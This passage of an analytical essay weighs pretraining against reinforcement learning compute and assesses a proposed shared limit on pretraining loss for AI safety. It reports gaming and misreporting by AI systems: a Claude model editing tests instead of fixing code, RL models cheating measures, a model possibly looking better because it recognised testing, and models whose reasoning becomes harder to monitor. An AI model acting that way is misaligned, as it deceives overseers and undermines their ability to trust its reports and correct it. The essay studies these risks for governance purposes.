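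Cursor's next step suggests that it sees limits to this approach. With SpaceXAI, it is training a much larger model from scratch, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's total, the new model will use roughly 67 times the compute of Kimi K2.5's pretraining, all of which could have gone into more RL on the Kimi base. By Composer 2, Cursor had already passed the reference example's threshold for replacing a base, about 2.6 times the old pretraining run. But that threshold assumes that Cursor could pretrain as efficiently as Moonshot, and Cursor had never trained a frontier base, so it had good reason to borrow one for longer.

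### DeepSeek and Moonshot

Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot is a good example of a follower using RL to overcome a weak base model. Both pretrain their own large base models and release the weights, and their models trail the best closed models by some months.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, and R1 scored close to the full o1 on mathematics and coding tests. The RL for R1-Zero took less than 4% of the GPU-hours used for the base model and RL combined. DeepSeek needed so little RL because its base model already matched GPT-4o on many public tests (in the catch-up calculation, its P was close to the leader's) and because OpenAI had probably not yet done much RL either (the leader's R was small). DeepSeek's strong base therefore explains how it caught up so quickly, although RL made R1 much better than that base.

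Moonshot's case is harder to judge. Cursor built a model on Kimi K2.5's base that placed third on a coding index, so some of the gap between Moonshot and the leaders in coding was probably due to post-training rather than the base. This inference isn't certain, because Cursor continued pretraining on code before starting RL, and because the index tests a model together with the software that runs it.

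Ivanov estimates that about half of the yearly rise in the ECI across open-weight models came at a fixed pretraining loss, and the rest came with better base models. The companies behind these models improved pretraining and reinforcement learning at the same time, so we can't infer the elasticity of substitution between the two from the companies' lag behind the frontier. They would also lag by some months if they learned partly from the leaders' models, since they would have to wait for each one to come out.

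### Distillation as an alternative

A follower can also train on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation. For small models this works better than RL. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family. One was RL on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps, and the other was fine-tuning on reasoning text written by R1.

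| Test | After RL | After distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model was far better, although RL on a model of that size takes a lot of compute. This fits both Ord's argument that a model learns little from each RL attempt and the results Yue and colleagues got from a smaller model trained on R1's reasoning.

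In the catch-up calculation, distillation gives the follower some of the benefit of both the teacher's pretraining and its RL, and requires only the teacher's answers and the follower's own fine-tuning. It therefore does not move the follower along the isoquant. A follower with a base of 1 unit, which could never catch up through RL at an elasticity of 0.5, might still get much closer through distillation.

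Distillation requires a better model whose outputs the follower can collect, and the leading companies make this harder by not showing their models' full reasoning. A model trained only to imitate another also has trouble surpassing it, so a follower that relied on distillation would stay behind the leader unless it added its own RL, a better base model or both. The result also applies to small models and is weak evidence about a developer at the frontier, which has no stronger model to copy. Under a shared limit on pretraining, every leading company would be in that position.

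### A shared limit on pretraining

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 would put even the richest developers in the follower's position. Under it, developers would use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards, with common limits based on loss "and other measurements". *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

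He expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure, though he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026 was at 0.732. At the pace that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured for 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four months. At the pace of 2022–2025, it would reach 0.70 in a year and a half and 0.68 in nearly two and a half years. A limit set just above this range would therefore restrict OpenAI's pretraining almost at once.

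According to 机器之心's summary, Pachocki argues for using loss because it measures broad ability in one number and, unlike benchmark scores, does not reach a maximum. It might also provide warning of untested abilities, and developers can measure it before RL, which may carry risks of its own. He acknowledges that loss does not reflect advances made after pretraining.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. At the recent pace, Anthropic's loss falls by about 0.005 in six weeks, which is less than half the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and the strongest internal model.

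### What a limit would achieve

How much a limit on pretraining compute slows progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between pretraining and RL compute. Suppose the limit is 10 units, and a developer that spends 10 units on pretraining and 10 on RL now has ten times as much total compute. Without the limit, it would use 100 units on each stage and gain 10 points. With the limit, it keeps pretraining at 10 units and uses the other 190 on RL. When the limit ends, it trains a base model with 100 units and repeats the same RL on it.

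| Elasticity | RL needed to match the unrestricted gain | Points gained under the limit | Jump when the limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 190 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 284 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | never | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | never | 0 | 10.0 |

If the two stages are perfect substitutes, the developer still gets its 10 points under the limit, but in a different way. At an elasticity of substitution of 1, the limit removes about a third of the gain, and at 0.5 nearly three quarters. A limit on pretraining therefore works best if pretraining and RL are strong complements. Complementarity also makes capability rise more abruptly when the limit ends, because a better base model immediately makes the RL methods and compute the developer has built up more productive.

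Larsen and colleagues raise a related concern that companies under a limit would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, and a company that broke the agreement or stole the methods could then quickly catch up with the trend from before the limit. They suggest restricting research on pretraining algorithms as well as pretraining runs. They still favour the limit as it stands, because a later surge is harmful only if it outweighs the time gained, and because developers might never use all the stored-up progress if they lifted the limits gradually.

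The table assumes that the limit fixes the amount of pretraining compute, but a developer under a limit on loss can still change that amount. As its methods improve, it can reach the same loss with less compute and use the rest for RL. It can also train a smaller model on more text, so that each RL attempt takes less compute. Either change would raise the score a little for any elasticity above zero.

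### What each side needs to be true

Pachocki's limit can hold back general capability by itself only if the elasticity is well below 1 and RL already uses a large share of compute. His phrase "other measurements" could include a limit that also covers RL. The effect of such a limit would not depend on the elasticity in the same way.

Kaplan, replying in December 2026, argues that loss is an excellent tool for research and forecasting but a poor basis for a limit on its own. As evidence that loss misses the gains from RL, he notes that a limit on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was clearly more capable. This shows that RL added a great deal to a fixed base model when OpenAI had done little RL. The same pattern would appear early on with an elasticity of 0.5. Developers could keep making similar gains under a limit only if the elasticity were about 1 or higher, or if RL's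 share of compute were still far below the optimum.

Cursor's results modestly support Kaplan on this point, at least for coding, since RL was still improving the model after post-training had used more compute than pretraining. The ceilings in the smallest chess models support Pachocki. Neither result is close to a test at frontier scale.

Kaplan also objects that developers could game the measure. According to 机器之心, he says a developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the model after RL by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other training objectives, or letting the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. Customers do not choose models by their pretraining loss, so a worse figure would do the company almost no harm. Making an index like the ECI look worse would mean selling a worse product or lying about it, and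 an auditor could catch that lie more easily.

In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter "Z" would have infinite loss on any text containing one but could otherwise be very capable. Auditors would notice this but might find it hard to judge whether a new tokenizer or training objective counts as cheating.

A limit on pretraining loss needs auditors most if pretraining and RL are complements, which is also when the limit would otherwise work best. If RL is a poor substitute for pretraining, a developer can make progress only with a better base model, so it has a strong reason to hide one. If RL easily replaces pretraining, the developer can make most of the same progress legally and has little reason to disguise its model's loss.

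Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If a tokenizer produced 30% more tokens from the same code, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-6.2 Astra, whose loss is 0.761, would have a loss of 0.585 and already be past a limit of 0.70. Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. The third party would also need to measure loss per byte of text, as Magic does, rather than per token.

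### Limits on the finished model and on total compute

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's score on an index like the ECI, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. 机器之心 adds that he wants companies to give outside evaluators access similar to their own staff's, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised. He would also combine the measures with Amodei's proposed pause between finishing a new frontier model and using it for capabilities research.

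A limit on the finished model's score would treat all mixes of pretraining and RL compute that reach the same score alike. Regulators would not need to know the elasticity of substitution between the two, and a developer would gain nothing by moving compute from one stage to the other. But nobody can measure the score until RL is well under way, whereas pretraining loss is available when pretraining ends. A benchmark index also covers only the abilities it tests, and Pachocki is worried about abilities that nobody has thought to test.

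Existing rules mostly rely on training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their main duties to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold on the total compute of both stages would match capability only if pretraining and RL were perfect substitutes, because only then would models with the same total be equally capable. Even then, it would miss capability gains from better methods. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the threshold, and since June 2026 the company has asked for it to be lowered to 10²⁵ FLOP.

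Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, raised a version of this problem early. Governments were writing rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the way to more capable AI, while companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Composer 2.5 illustrates the difficulty. One company pretrained the base model, another did most of the training, and a rule that counted only pretraining would have missed about 85% of the compute.

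### Whether the RL route is riskier

Kaplan's last objection is about safety. If developers could not improve their base models, he expects them to run very heavy RL on small, cheap ones, and perhaps to slip next-token prediction into the RL stage. He thinks this could produce models less well aligned with what people want.

This concern also depends on the elasticity. At 0.5, RL soon stops adding much, so a developer under a pretraining limit has little reason to keep expanding RL, but at 1 or above the incentive is strong. In the example, the developer uses 19 times as much RL compute and still gets almost two thirds of its normal gain. Kaplan's worry about RL is therefore consistent with his complaint that loss misses its gains. Anyone who thinks a limit on pretraining would stop progress has less reason to fear the RL it would encourage.

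His evidence comes from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training around the same time. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from smallest base to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan's explanation is that a smarter base generalises better from alignment training. But RL amplifies any flaw in its rewards. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report.

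Cursor warns that models in RL will look for ways to cheat, for instance by splitting code into artificially small functions to satisfy a measure of complexity. Patel and AJ recall that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited a program's tests instead of fixing the program, and that Anthropic greatly reduced the problem in Claude 4 with better environments, clearer rewards and monitoring. The risk of cheating under heavy RL therefore depends on the quality of the environments as well as the amount of compute.

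The audit is much weaker evidence for the claim about limits. Kaplan calls it preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four models to recognise that it was being tested, which could have made it look better than it is. The four models also differ in capability as well as in their bases, with the larger ones more capable. A developer under a limit would instead be choosing between a strong base with moderate RL and a weaker base with much more RL, both reaching the same capability. The audit doesn't show which of those two models would behave worse.

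OpenAI, by contrast, worries that a model with a better base can do more without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra became somewhat less legible, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor.

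A more direct test would compare two models with the same AECI score, one built on a stronger base model and the other on a weaker base model with more RL. Researchers could give both the same alignment audit and measure how often each recognised that it was being tested and how much of its reasoning a monitor could follow.
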